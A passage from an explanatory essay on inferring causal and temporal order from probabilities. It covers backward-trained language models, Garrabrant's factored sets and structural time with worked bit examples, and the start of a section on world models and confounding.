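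The argument also assumes a direction of time. Reversible laws work equally well from the final state to the initial one, so applying the postulate to final states and the reversed law would prove that entropy cannot fall towards the past. Janzing and colleagues apply it only to initial states, arguing that whoever prepares a state need not know the law. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but part of what needs explaining is why people can prepare initial states and not final ones.

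*Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) similarly objects that adding a time-asymmetric restriction to the laws of motion, because everyday observation suggests one, would be "to impose, not to explain". The past hypothesis places the asymmetry in the initial state instead, but *Disappearing Without a Trace* (2023) endorses Huw Price's argument that a special initial state needs explaining as much as a special final state would. *Time arrow without past hypothesis* (2023) tries to avoid the hypothesis, and proves for a toy model that an arrow of time can emerge from typical configurations under reversible laws.

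We can still use the postulate to infer the order of a recording, because this requires only that initial states are usually independent of the laws, whatever the reason.

### Language models trained backwards

Text also has a direction. A language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it, but we can also train one to predict each token from the ones after it. Its *loss* is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. Perfect forward and backward models would have equal losses because, as with altitude and temperature, we can split the joint probability of a text in either order. Text still isn't reversible, because text and its reversal have different probabilities even though they are equally predictable on average, as *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) explains.

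Claude Shannon noted this equality in 1951. He found that people felt guessing previous letters was much harder than guessing next letters, but they scored only slightly worse. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) repeated the comparison with language models in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*. They trained pairs of models on the same web text with the same settings, changing only the token order. The table shows how much higher the backward model's loss was.

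| Parameters | 4.9 million | 22 million | 55.6 million | 162 million | 405 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.33% | +0.11% | +0.26% | +0.49% | +0.76% |
| French | +0.15% | +1.49% | +1.64% | +2.07% | +2.65% |

For the largest models in the table, the forward and backward losses were 2.880 and 2.902 in English, and 2.788 and 2.862 in French. In geometric mean, the backward model gave the correct token about 2% less probability in English and 7% less in French. The gap grew as the context length increased from 16 to 512 tokens. Larger models also predicted text better forwards than backwards in six other languages, including Turkish, Finnish and Vietnamese.

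Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of computing or learning the backward predictions. They illustrate this with texts that consist of two prime numbers followed by their product. A model predicting forwards has to multiply the primes, while one predicting backwards has to factor the product, which is much harder. A perfect model would have a total loss of 17.6 nats per text in either direction, but the trained models reached about 22 forwards and 30 backwards.

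Ordinary text contains few products of primes, so they add a more general argument about *sparse* rules, in which each output depends on few inputs. Suppose four bits x₁ to x₄ produce four others, with + standing for XOR:

y₁ = x₁,  y₂ = x₁ + x₂,  y₃ = x₂ + x₃,  y₄ = x₃ + x₄.

Each y depends on at most two x's, but x₄ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ depends on all four y's. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, models learned sparse rules, in which each output depends on few inputs, more easily. The paper suggests that languages evolved to be sparse in the forward direction because people teach and learn them in that direction, but the experiments do not show that human languages evolved this way.

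Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that a perfect model has the same loss for any fixed token order, not only forwards and backwards. They criticise earlier comparisons for retraining the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, on reversed text. Papadopoulos and colleagues, whom they include in this criticism, did so only as a check, and their main comparison used the same tokens in both directions. With stricter controls, Luo and colleagues trained 27 models on neuroscience papers and again found a small forward advantage that grew with model size.

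They trace differences between token orders to biases in *attention*, the mechanism these models use to weigh earlier tokens, including a preference for nearby and very distant ones. Such biases can't fully explain the forward advantage, since Papadopoulos and colleagues also found it in larger recurrent networks, an older design without attention. The advantage also doesn't necessarily matter in practice. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained backwards had higher losses than forward models but did about as well on a benchmark where they had to pick the real one of two versions of a neuroscience result.

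## What is a factored set, and how does it define "before"?

Every method so far starts from variables that somebody has chosen, and the car example showed how much that choice can matter. Garrabrant wanted to start instead from only a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and to give equal treatment to every variable that could be defined on those outcomes. But many of these variables are functions of one another, and causal graphs handle such variables badly.

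### When one variable determines another

Take a gas in a container. Let E be the list of its particles' energies, M their mean, which fixes the gas's temperature, and R a thermometer reading equal to M plus a random error. Two conditional independences hold:

- E and R are independent given M, because the reading depends on the particles only through their mean.
- M and R are independent given E, because anyone who knows every energy already knows the mean, and the reading can add nothing.

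Garrabrant and colleagues use an example of this form (a vector, its mean and a noisy copy of the mean) to show that sometimes no causal graph satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness. A graph never implies that two linked variables are independent, whichever other variables are held fixed. Faithfulness therefore forbids links between E and R and between M and R. Without those links, the Markov condition would make R independent of the gas, but a working thermometer's reading depends on the gas. The natural graph E → M → R has the correct causes but violates faithfulness because it doesn't imply the second independence.

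If every combination of values had positive probability, the two independences would make R independent of the gas. But a deterministic relation gives some combinations zero probability, such as a list of energies paired with the wrong mean. Garrabrant proposes replacing the graph with a structure that allows for deterministic relations.

### Partitions and factorisations

Toss two coins and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The possible outcomes are 00, 01, 10 and 11. A *partition* divides the outcomes into non-empty groups so that each outcome belongs to exactly one group. Every variable defines a partition, which groups together the outcomes where the variable has the same value. Three partitions divide these four outcomes into pairs:

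- the first coin: {00, 01} and {10, 11}
- the second coin: {00, 10} and {01, 11}
- whether the coins match: {00, 11} and {01, 10}

A *factorisation* is a set of partitions, called factors, with the property that picking one group from each factor always leaves exactly one outcome in common. No factor may consist of a single group. The first and second coins form a factorisation: picking {10, 11} and {00, 10}, for instance, leaves only 10. A set of four outcomes has exactly four factorisations:

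1. the single partition {00}, {01}, {10}, {11}
2. the first coin and the second coin
3. the first coin and the match
4. the second coin and the match

A *factored set* is a set together with one of its factorisations. Multiplying the numbers of groups in the factors gives the number of outcomes, so a set of prime size has only one factorisation, which has a single factor. A set of six outcomes has 61 factorisations, and a set of twelve has 13,638,241. The sequence of these counts by set size was missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences until Garrabrant added it in 2021.

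We can picture the outcomes as cells in a box with one axis per factor. Garrabrant and colleagues start with the axes and call the resulting box a *factored space*. The factors play the same role as the noise terms in a structural causal model, since they vary independently and together determine everything else. A *product distribution* is any probability distribution under which the factors are independent.

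### History and structural time

The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Let the factors be the two coins, U₁ and U₂. Let X be the first coin, and let Y be 1 if at least one coin lands heads.

| Variable | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = U₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | U₁ |
| U₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | U₂ |
| Y = U₁ or U₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | U₁, U₂ |
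| Match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | U₁, U₂ |

The history of Y includes both coins, because it has to determine Y in every case. If the first coin lands heads, that alone determines Y, but if it lands tails, Y also depends on the second coin.

Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories have no factor in common. The two coins are structurally independent, but X and Y are not, because their histories share U₁. X is *before* Y in structural time, which the first section called dependence order, if Y's history contains X's history. X is *strictly before* Y if Y's history also contains another factor, as it does here. Y and the match have the same history, so each is before the other but neither is strictly before. Neither coin is before the other.

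The order depends on the factorisation, as the same four outcomes show.

| Factors | History of first coin | History of second coin | History of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor with four groups | That factor | That factor | That factor |
| First coin, second coin | First coin | Second coin | Both factors |
| First coin, match | First coin | Both factors | Match |
| Second coin, match | Both factors | Second coin | Match |

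The third row fits someone who tosses the first coin, decides at random whether the second should match it, and then places the second coin accordingly. Here the first coin is strictly before the second. We need evidence from probabilities to choose between the rows, but once we have chosen, it no longer matters which columns someone recorded. In the car example, if the battery and the starter are factors, then "exactly one of the two is faulty" is a variable that comes after both.

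History also depends on what a function computes, not on how it is written. Let V be 1 when the first coin's value equals the match column's. The formula for V uses both coins, but V always equals the second coin, so its history is U₂ alone and it is structurally independent of the first coin. D-separation, an older rule, extends causal graphs to variables that are functions of others. Mayer (2025) points out in *A Theory of Structural Independence* that D-separation leaves those functions unspecified, so it would miss an independence like this one.

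Every variable has a smallest set of factors that determines it. Suppose two sets of factors, J and K, each determine the variable. Take two outcomes that agree on every factor J and K share. Because the factors vary freely, some third outcome matches the first on all of J and the second on all of K. Since J and K each determine the variable, it has the same value in all three outcomes. So the shared factors alone determine it. Garrabrant calls the function that builds such mixed outcomes a *chimera function*.

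### What changes when an event is known

That argument fails once we learn that an event has happened, because the mixed outcome may no longer be possible. Suppose we learn that the two coins agree, which leaves only 00 and 11. Now U₁ alone determines the first coin, and so does U₂ alone. These two sets share no factors, so there is no longer a single smallest set that determines the coin. If we assigned U₁ to the first coin and U₂ to the second, the coins would count as structurally independent given that they agree, even though seeing one reveals the other.

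The definition of *conditional history* therefore adds a requirement. A set of factors must determine the variable among the remaining outcomes, and the set's remaining values must also combine freely with those of all the other factors. When the coins agree, U₁ alone fails the second requirement, because each coin can still be 0 or 1 but 01 and 10 are impossible. Only the empty set and the full set meet it, and the empty set doesn't determine either coin, so both coins have the conditional history {U₁, U₂}.

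Conditioning can also shrink a history. If the first coin lands tails, Y equals the second coin, so its conditional history is U₂. If the first coin lands heads, Y is certain to be 1, so its conditional history is empty. Two variables are structurally independent *given a third* if their conditional histories are disjoint for every value of the third.

To apply these definitions to the gas, suppose it has two particles, each with energy 0 or 1. The factors U₁ and U₂ determine the particles' energies, and a third factor, N, determines the thermometer's error.

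| What we know | History of energies E | History of mean M | History of reading R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | U₁, U₂ | U₁, U₂ | U₁, U₂, N |
| M = 1/2 | U₁, U₂ | Empty | N |
| M = 0 or M = 1 | Empty | Empty | N |
| E | Empty | Empty | N |

E and R have disjoint histories at every value of M, and M and R have disjoint histories at every value of E. When no values are known, R's history shares factors with the histories of both E and M. No graph could represent all three facts together.

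Variables can still be statistically independent without being structurally independent. Suppose a sender adds a random key bit to a message bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and transmits the sum. If the key is a fair coin, the message is independent of the key and of the transmitted bit, but the key and the transmitted bit together reveal the message. Histories can't reproduce this pattern, because a history that shares no factors with either of two others shares none with their union. The message and the transmitted bit share a factor, so they are structurally dependent. The same pattern appears with two fair coins and a variable for whether they match, and Garrabrant concedes that the theory has no reasonable way to treat four equally likely outcomes. Factored sets therefore remove the failures of faithfulness that come from determinism, but not those that come from numerical coincidence.

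### The main theorem

The central result connects histories to probabilities by showing that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are conditionally independent given Z in every product distribution.

One direction is fairly simple to prove. If the histories are disjoint, X and Y are functions of separate groups of independent factors, and the requirement on conditional histories keeps those groups independent after conditioning. The other direction is harder because it requires showing that independence holds for every choice of the factors' probabilities only if the histories are disjoint.

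The two coins show why this is plausible. Suppose the first lands heads with probability p and the second with probability q. For each pair of variables below, we take the probability that both are 1 and subtract the product of their separate probabilities of being 1. The pair is independent exactly when this difference is zero.

| Pair | Difference |
|---|---|
| First coin, second coin | 0 |
| First coin, match | p(1 − p)(2q − 1) |
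| First coin, Y | p(1 − p)(1 − q) |

All three are polynomials in p and q, but only the first is zero everywhere. The second is zero when the second coin is fair, which is the coincidence described in the first section.

Garrabrant's proof assigns a polynomial to each event. Let a₀ and a₁ stand for the first coin's two values, and b₀ and b₁ for the second's. The outcome 10 becomes the term a₁b₀, and an event's polynomial is the sum of its outcomes' terms.

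| Event | Polynomial | Factorised |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome | a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₁b₁ | (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) |
| First coin heads | a₁b₀ + a₁b₁ | a₁(b₀ + b₁) |
| Coins agree | a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ | Impossible |

The polynomial splits into a product of smaller polynomials exactly where groups of factors can still vary without constraining each other. When the coins agree, it doesn't split, because neither coin can vary without the other.

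Now write Q(z) for the polynomial of the event Z = z, Q(x, z) for that of X = x and Z = z together, and so on. If X and Y are independent given Z in every product distribution, then

Q(x, z) · Q(y, z) = Q(z) · Q(x, y, z)

holds for all positive values of the symbols, so the two sides must be the same polynomial. Take a piece of Q(z) that can't split any further. It divides the left side, so it divides Q(x, z) or Q(y, z), just as a prime number that divides a product divides one of the numbers multiplied. In fact it must divide Q(x, z) for every x or Q(y, z) for every y, since otherwise some x and some y would violate the equation. If it divides Q(x, z) for every x, the factors in that piece have no effect on X given z, so they are not in X's conditional history. The same goes for Y, so no factor can belong to both conditional histories.

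The two coins are dependent given that they agree, because when both values are heads, the left side is (a₁b₁)², which is not divisible by a₀b₀ + a₁b₁.

Garrabrant and colleagues base their proof on a different argument. Take two product distributions P and P′ that differ only in the probabilities of one factor. Their average is a product distribution too, so if events A and B are independent given C in every product distribution, they are independent in all three. Writing out the three equations and cancelling gives

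[P(A | C) − P′(A | C)] · [P(B | C) − P′(B | C)] = 0.

Changing the probabilities of a single factor can therefore alter the probability of A or of B, but not of both.

In a stronger version of the theorem, an independence is structural if it holds in all the product distributions within some small distance of a given one, because a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere. So if an independence is not structural, an arbitrarily small change in the factors' probabilities can destroy it. Inferring factors from data requires assuming that the independences in the true distribution are structural, much as inferring a graph requires assuming faithfulness.

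### "Before" as a property of independence

The order can also be defined without comparing histories directly. X is before Y if and only if every variable structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X.

If Y's history contains X's, then any variable that depends on none of Y's factors also depends on none of X's. Conversely, if X depends on some factor that Y does not, that factor is independent of Y but not of X. If we add a third coin U₃ to the example, it is independent of both Y and X, as the rule requires. U₂ is independent of X but not of Y, so Y is not before X.

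By the main theorem, this rule still holds if we replace structural independence with ordinary independence in every product distribution. Independence in a single distribution is not enough. For example, if both coins are fair, the first coin is statistically independent of the match but not of itself, so the rule would wrongly imply that the first coin is not before the match.

Garrabrant considers it natural to interpret time as a closure property of independence, and expects this interpretation to outlast the particular formalism. The mathematics supports a narrower claim, that the independences fully determine the order, so accepting a set of product distributions means accepting an order. In this order, a function of Y never comes after Y, because whatever determines Y also determines the function. The mean energy of a gas is simultaneous in this sense with the list of its particles'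 energies, and rounding a measurement can make it earlier but never later.

### From causal graphs to factored spaces

Garrabrant and colleagues convert a causal graph into a factored space by giving each variable one factor for every combination of its direct causes' values. The factor holds the value that the variable will take if its causes have those values. For the 100 towns, with altitude → temperature, this gives three factors:

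| Factor | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Altitude | High 0.40, low 0.60 |
| Temperature if high | Cold 0.75, warm 0.25 |
| Temperature if low | Cold 0.25, warm 0.75 |

A town's altitude determines which of the other two factors gives its temperature. This rule reproduces the original table. The history of altitude contains only the first factor, while the history of temperature contains all three, so altitude is strictly before temperature.

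The space has eight outcomes, while the table has only four combinations of altitude and temperature. A function therefore maps each outcome to an observation, and the space and the function together form a *factored space model*. The number of outcomes can grow quickly. The car example needs one factor each for the battery and the starter, four for the failure to start and two for the driver's lateness, which makes 256 outcomes for 16 observable combinations.

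The independences that the graph implies among its variables are exactly the structural independences among them in the new space. In the chain altitude → temperature → bills, learning that a town is cold makes altitude and both temperature factors dependent on one another. The factor for bills in cold towns stays independent of them, so altitude and bills are structurally independent given temperature. The graph's ancestor relation becomes structural time. Mayer notes that the independences and the time order together determine the whole graph. The independences show which variables are linked, and the order gives the direction of each link.

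The conversion also adds the assumption that the temperature a town would have on high ground is independent of the temperature it would have on low ground. No table of actual towns could test this, because each town has only one altitude. In the first section's model, a single random number U determined both temperatures, so any town that would be cold on low ground would also be cold on high ground. That model corresponds to a different factored space, with altitude and U as its factors. Both spaces produce the same table and put altitude before temperature.

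Going from factored spaces back to graphs is not always possible, as the gas shows.

### Continuous variables and infinitely many factors

Garrabrant's theorem covers only finite sets, which excludes temperatures measured on a continuous scale. Mayer extends it to arbitrary random variables and to any number of factors, even infinitely many.

A continuous variable Z takes any particular value with probability zero, so one can't compute conditional histories one event at a time. Mayer instead defines the history for all values of Z at once, as a set of factors that depends on Z's value, and ignores differences that have probability zero. This requires a *reference distribution* to specify which events have probability zero. The theorem then covers every product distribution that also gives those events probability zero. The polynomial proof no longer works, so Mayer generalises the argument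 that changes one factor at a time.

One of Mayer's examples shows why the reference distribution is necessary. It has two factors, each a number from one of two intervals. A typical value of Z leaves four possible points, which form the corners of a rectangle. These points combine two values of one factor with two values of the other in all four ways, so by the finite test the factors can still vary freely. But Z maps areas to areas unevenly, and under the uniform distribution one corner is slightly less likely than the other three. With the settings that Mayer illustrates, each factor is in its first interval with probability 0.508 given Z. If the factors were independent, both would be in their first intervals with probability 0.258, but the actual probability is 0.254. A different distribution, which gives each corner probability 1/4, makes the factors independent. No single definition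 of history could therefore be right for every product distribution.

Garrabrant had expected the theorem to fail for infinitely many factors. In an infinite sequence of independent coins, let X be whether every coin lands tails and Y whether every coin lands heads. Both seem to depend on every coin, so they ought to be structurally dependent. But in every product distribution, at least one of the two events has probability zero, so X and Y are statistically independent. Under Mayer's definition, whichever event has probability zero in the reference distribution has an empty history, so X and Y count as structurally independent and the theorem holds. The drawback is that "before" now depends partly on which events we treat as having probability zero.

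## Can factored sets recover temporal order from probabilities, and is that order time?

The order defined in the last section depends on the factors, which nobody observes directly. People can observe a set of outcomes and how often each occurs. Garrabrant's method infers an order from these observations by looking for what all the factored sets that could have produced them have in common.

### When an order counts as inferred

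The *sample space* is the set of outcomes that an observer can tell apart. A *model* of the sample space is a factored set with a function from its elements to these outcomes, like the factored space models of the last section. The factored set can contain differences between elements that the observer can't see.

The evidence goes into what Garrabrant calls an *orthogonality database*, which lists the pairs of variables that must be structurally independent, either outright or given a third variable, and the pairs that must not be. A model fits if it agrees with every entry. The data imply that X is before Y if X's history is strictly contained in Y's in every model that fits.

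If one model fits, so do infinitely many, because one can always add a factor that the function ignores. Establishing an order therefore requires a proof, not just checking models one by one. Adding entries to the database can rule out models but never add them, so an order that follows from a few entries still follows when there are more.

Inferring the second list from data is safer than inferring the first. Two variables that are dependent in the true distribution cannot be structurally independent, but two variables may be independent only by a coincidence of the exact probabilities, and putting them on the first list assumes that this is not the case.

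### Two bits

Suppose a line transmits single bits. The bit sent, X, is 1 in 30% of cases. The line flips 20% of bits, whichever value was sent, and the bit received is Y. Someone who doesn't know which column is which sees these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| X = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 |

Let V be 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they agree. V is another way of dividing the same four outcomes, and it counts as a variable like any other in the factored set framework. X and Y differ in 0.14/0.70 = 20% of cases when X is 0 and in 0.06/0.30 = 20% when X is 1, so V is independent of X.

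Garrabrant needs only two database entries to order X and Y. The first is that X and V are structurally independent. The second is that V is not structurally independent of itself, which means that V varies. H_X, H_Y and H_V denote the histories of X, Y and V in any model that fits the database.

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in H_X is in H_Y or H_V.
2. H_X and H_V have no factor in common, so H_X is contained in H_Y.
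3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same reasoning H_V is contained in H_Y.
4. V varies, so H_V contains at least one factor. That factor is in H_Y but not in H_X, so X is strictly before Y.

The first step of the printed proof has an intersection sign where it needs a union. The factored set with factors X and V is a model that fits, so the result isn't vacuous.

A model with the opposite order can produce the same table. It draws Y first, then sets X to 1 with probability 9.7% if Y is 0 and 63% if Y is 1, using a separate factor for each case. In this model the histories of X and V both contain all three factors, so X and V are independent only by coincidence. If Y were 1 in half of all cases and nothing else changed, X and Y would differ in 29% of cases when X is 0 and in 13% when X is 1. The database rules out this model only under the assumption that no such coincidences occur.

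### The same test as additive noise

Since Y is X plus independent noise, with 1 + 1 = 0, the example is also an additive noise model for bits, like the 100 towns. The chance of a flip has to be the same for both values of the cause. Writing p(x, y) for the four probabilities and cross-multiplying, this becomes

p(0,0) · p(1,0) = p(0,1) · p(1,1).

Here both sides are 0.0336. If the noise is added to Y instead, the condition is p(0,0) · p(0,1) = p(1,0) · p(1,1), which fails because the two sides are 0.0784 and 0.0144. Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, picture the possible distributions of two bits as points in a tetrahedron. Each condition describes a curved surface inside it. A distribution chosen at random would almost certainly lie on neither surface, so the two-bit argument would give no order.

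The factored-set proof is more general than the usual additive noise argument in one respect, because it covers every factored set that fits, however many hidden factors it has. Additive noise methods compare only two models, one for each direction.

But this generality also weakens the conclusions we can draw about causes. Lee and Spekkens prove that if one bit influences another, a model in which only hidden common causes connect them can produce the same distributions. For the line, X could be an exact copy of a hidden bit M, with Y equal to M plus the noise, as with the barometer and the storm. X then has no effect on Y but still comes before it in structural time, because X depends only on M while Y depends on both M and the noise.

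Mayer extends the two-bit argument to real numbers. Suppose temperature falls by one degree per 100 metres. Adding altitude in hundreds of metres to temperature in degrees then gives the temperature corrected to sea level. If this sum is independent of altitude, and not by coincidence, the same proof shows that altitude comes before temperature. To conclude that altitude is also a direct or indirect cause of temperature, Mayer assumes that each variable in the causal model has its own noise. The copied bit violates this assumption, because M determines X completely.

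The proof also requires that the effect and the noise together determine the cause. If Y = X² + E, then Y and E determine X² but not the sign of X. The argument puts X² before Y but does not order X relative to Y, because the sign might come from a separate factor that Y does not depend on. An additive noise method would still identify X as the cause.

### A third bit

Now suppose a lamp connected to the receiving end lights for 90% of the 1s that arrive and never for a 0. Let Z be 1 if the lamp lights.

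Y and Z alone don't show which comes first. Their probabilities also fit a process in which the lamp lights at random 34% of the time, and the received bit is 1 whenever the lamp is lit and 6% of the time when it isn't. Neither direction fits an additive-noise model, so the two-bit argument doesn't apply.

Garrabrant's second example adds X to the data and gives the order X, Y, Z. The database needs six entries, all of which hold for the lamp.

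| Entry | In the lamp example |
|---|---|
| X and V independent | The line flips 20% of bits whichever value was sent |
| X and Z independent given Y | The lamp responds only to the bit received |
| V and Z independent given Y | Same |
| X and Z dependent | The lamp lights for 72% of the 1s sent and 18% of the 0s |
| V and Z dependent | The lamp lights for 63% of flipped bits and 27% of the others |
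| Z varies given Y | The lamp misses 10% of the 1s received |

The two-bit argument shows that X and V are before Y. Since X and V also determine Y, the history of Y consists of exactly their factors. Given Y, X and V determine each other, so any conditional history given Y contains either all of these factors or none. X still varies given Y, so its conditional history contains all of them, and Z's contains none because Z is structurally independent of X given Y.

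The factors in Y's history can therefore affect Z only by changing Y. At least one of them does affect Z, because X and Z are dependent, so a change in Y can change Z. Each factor in Y's history can change Y, so each is also in Z's history. Z also varies given Y, so it depends on at least one further factor. Y is therefore strictly before Z.

From the columns X, Y and Z, the PC algorithm would return two links without directions, as it does for any chain. In the factored-set proof, V is a second influence on Y that is independent of the first, like the starter in the car example. V is a deterministic function of X and Y, so it requires no new measurements, but this is also why causal graphs can't use it in this way.

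### Data that fit no model

Suppose people in a population tend to have similar percentile ranks for age and height. Let X be whether someone is older than the median age and Y whether they are taller than the median height. Half of the people are above each median, so as many people are old and short as young and tall. The chance that X and Y differ is therefore the same for old and young people, and also for tall and short people.

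The two-bit argument now seems to show both that age is before height and that height is before age, because no model fits. V would have to share no factor with X or Y, but X and Y together determine V, so V's history would be empty and V could not vary. Formally, every order follows when no model fits, so one has to check that the database is consistent before reading an order from it.

Splitting at the medians created the coincidence, and it is correct that the method gives no answer in that case. But other ways of splitting the same data produce definite answers. Suppose half of the population have exactly the same percentile rank for height as for age, while for the other half the two ranks are independent.

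| Count as old above the | Count as tall above the | Chance that the two differ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 50th percentile | 25% for old and young, tall and short | None, no model fits |
| 25th percentile | 40th percentile | 30% for old and young | Age before height |
| 40th percentile | 25th percentile | 30% for tall and short | Height before age |

The ranks for age and height are interchangeable in this population, so the data give no reason to prefer either order, and the answers come entirely from the cut-offs. Noise moves the frequency of 1s towards one half, so the two-bit test always puts the variable with the more uneven split first. On the line, for example, 30% of the bits sent are 1s, compared with 38% of the bits received.

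Such cut-offs exist for almost any two related continuous variables. If we fix the age cut-off and raise the height cut-off, the share of young people who are tall falls from 100% to zero, while the share of old people who are short rises from zero to 100%. At the height where the two shares are equal, the chance of a difference doesn't depend on whether someone is old.

Each of these independences disappears if the cut-off moves slightly, so they are coincidences too, and the assumption behind the database is false. But only the medians lead to a contradiction that reveals this. Starting from a set of outcomes makes the method depend less on a prior choice of variables, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes count as different.

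Selection can produce the same kind of error. In the skiing guide, the chance of a flip did not depend on temperature, so the two-bit argument would put temperature before altitude. Garrabrant suggests allowing models with a filter that hides some outcomes, though this would weaken the inference.

### Four equally likely outcomes

The two fair coins from the last section raise the same problem as the medians. If X and Y are the coins, no model fits all the independences among X, Y and V. Any two of these variables could be the factors, and the probabilities give no reason to prefer one pair over another.

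Fair coins have an exactly uniform distribution, and Garrabrant expects nearly uniform distributions to be common in one intended application. It uses *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant hoped to infer from these probabilities which mathematical facts depend on which. A statement about which nothing is known, such as that some distant digit of π is even, would often get a probability near one half.

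With nearly fair coins, the dependence is also hard to detect in practice. If both coins land heads 51% of the time, a match has a 51% chance when the first coin lands heads and a 49% chance when it lands tails. It takes about 10,000 tosses of both coins for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

### Envelopes

Even if the inferred order is correct, it may not be the order in which things happened. Suppose ten envelopes contain random numbers. Alice ends up knowing three of the numbers, and Bob ends up knowing all ten. This could happen in several ways:

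- Alice opens three envelopes, and later Bob opens all ten.
- Bob opens all ten, and later Alice opens three.
- Bob opens all ten and tells Alice three of the numbers.

Alice's knowledge depends on three of the factors that Bob's depends on, so in all three cases Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's. In the second case this reverses the clock order. In the third it also reverses the causal order, since deceiving Bob about the numbers would deceive Alice too.

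Defenders of structural time can point out that Alice's three numbers were settled no later than Bob's ten. The definition implies nothing more than this about clock time, and the objection doesn't refute it. Adding dates to the variables doesn't make the order match clock time any better. If Bob looks at noon and Alice looks an hour later, what Alice knows at one o'clock still comes before what Bob knew at noon in structural time, so on this evidence "before" means "depends on fewer basic facts".

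Noise changes this order. If Alice sometimes mishears Bob, her knowledge depends on a factor that his does not, so it is no longer before his. Instead, what Bob knows about those three numbers is strictly before what Alice knows, as the causal order requires. Mayer's condition that every variable has its own noise excludes the cases where the order is reversed, but it also excludes exact copies and exact functions, which factored sets were meant to handle.

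### Blue, green and grue

Garrabrant also reads the order as a ranking of concepts. Suppose a printer produces a 0 or a 1 in blue or green, choosing the number and colour independently. A symbol is *grue* if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and *bleen* if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. The words are adapted from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955.

Grue seems artificial, but it is hard to say why. We define it in terms of number and colour. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could instead define blue as "grue and 1, or bleen and 0", so the two vocabularies are logically symmetric.

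The probabilities distinguish colour from grue. If 30% of the symbols are 1s and 20% are green, the table for the line applies again, with number as X, green as V and grue as Y. Number and colour are independent, while grue depends on both. Number and colour are therefore strictly before grue, even though the printer produces all three properties at the same moment. For Garrabrant, this makes formal the idea that number and colour are more primitive than grue, and that being primitive is part of what makes a concept good to think with.

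This reading suits the mathematics better than the temporal one because it needs no clock or interventions. But it ranks concepts only relative to one process. If a printer selected the number and then independently selected grue or bleen, colour would be the derived concept.

It also doesn't solve Goodman's original puzzle, in which the colour words switch at a future date. An emerald is grue in that sense if someone examines it before the date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. The data contain no emeralds examined after the date, so there is no independence to test.

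### From proofs to data

Garrabrant did not know whether any algorithm can always decide if a given order follows from a given database. Searching through models can show that an order does not follow, by finding a model that fits the database but lacks the order. If the order does follow, the search never ends unless there is a limit on how large a model one needs to consider. Searching for proofs like the ones above can confirm an order, but nobody has shown that every order that follows has such a proof, or that one can find these proofs quickly.

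The database grows fast with the number of outcomes. There are 15 ways to partition four outcomes, 4,140 ways to partition the eight outcomes of three bits, and more than ten billion ways to partition sixteen outcomes. With three bits, there are already about 71 billion ways to choose two variables and a third to condition on. The lamp example needs only six entries, but someone had to know which six to look for.

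Each entry is either yes or no, but a finite sample gives only estimates. After 1,000 transmissions on the line, the flip rates for 0s and 1s could differ by about five percentage points by chance, so we could not distinguish equal rates of 20% from rates of 19% and 22%. If the rates are unequal, the proof no longer applies, and a large enough sample would lead us to remove the entry it depends on. Lee and Spekkens also start from exact probabilities, and say that in practice one should judge models by how well they fit the sample. Factored-set inference has no comparable measure of fit yet.

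It may be possible to infer order without any independences. A model with n two-valued factors has n adjustable probabilities, while a distribution over k outcomes has k − 1. If n is smaller than k − 1, the model can produce only a lower-dimensional subset of the possible distributions, and Garrabrant suggests that finding the data in such a subset would be evidence about the factors. Lee and Spekkens use this kind of constraint for two bits. Their catalogue covers every model with up to four hidden bits, and many models with five added nothing new. But their general procedure relies on computing a Gröbner basis, an algebraic calculation whose memory use can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and they doubt that it would scale.

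As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published software for factored-set inference or tested it on real data, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with those for the Tübingen pairs. Garrabrant's two examples are proofs about invented bits. The 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues develops the theory of structural independence but gives no inference algorithm. Mayer calls the 2025 example a toy and lists causal discovery as further work.

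## Do learned world models get causal direction from observation alone?

A system that learns to predict what it will observe might also learn causal direction without being explicitly trained to. The internal model it uses to predict is called a *world model*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several things called world models, including video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together.

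Low prediction error does not determine causal direction. Developers often train world models to minimise the same kind of loss as language models. For the 100 towns, the altitude-first and temperature-first models both have a loss of 1.78 bits per town, and no model can do better on that table. But the two models predict different results if somebody moved every town to high ground.

### Time, actions and changes of environment

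The order of frames in a video rules out causal arrows from later frames to earlier ones. It doesn't rule out hidden common causes, such as a drop in air pressure that both lowers a barometer's reading and brings a storm. It also doesn't give the causal direction between two things that change within the same frame.

An agent's own actions are better evidence of causal direction than observation alone, provided nothing unobserved affects both the action and its outcome. Logs of other people's actions often violate this condition. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and doctors treat 90% of the severe cases but only 10% of the mild ones. If the logs omit severity, an unobserved factor affects both treatment and recovery.

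| | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 50% | 30% |
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |
| All patients in the log | 54% | 75% |
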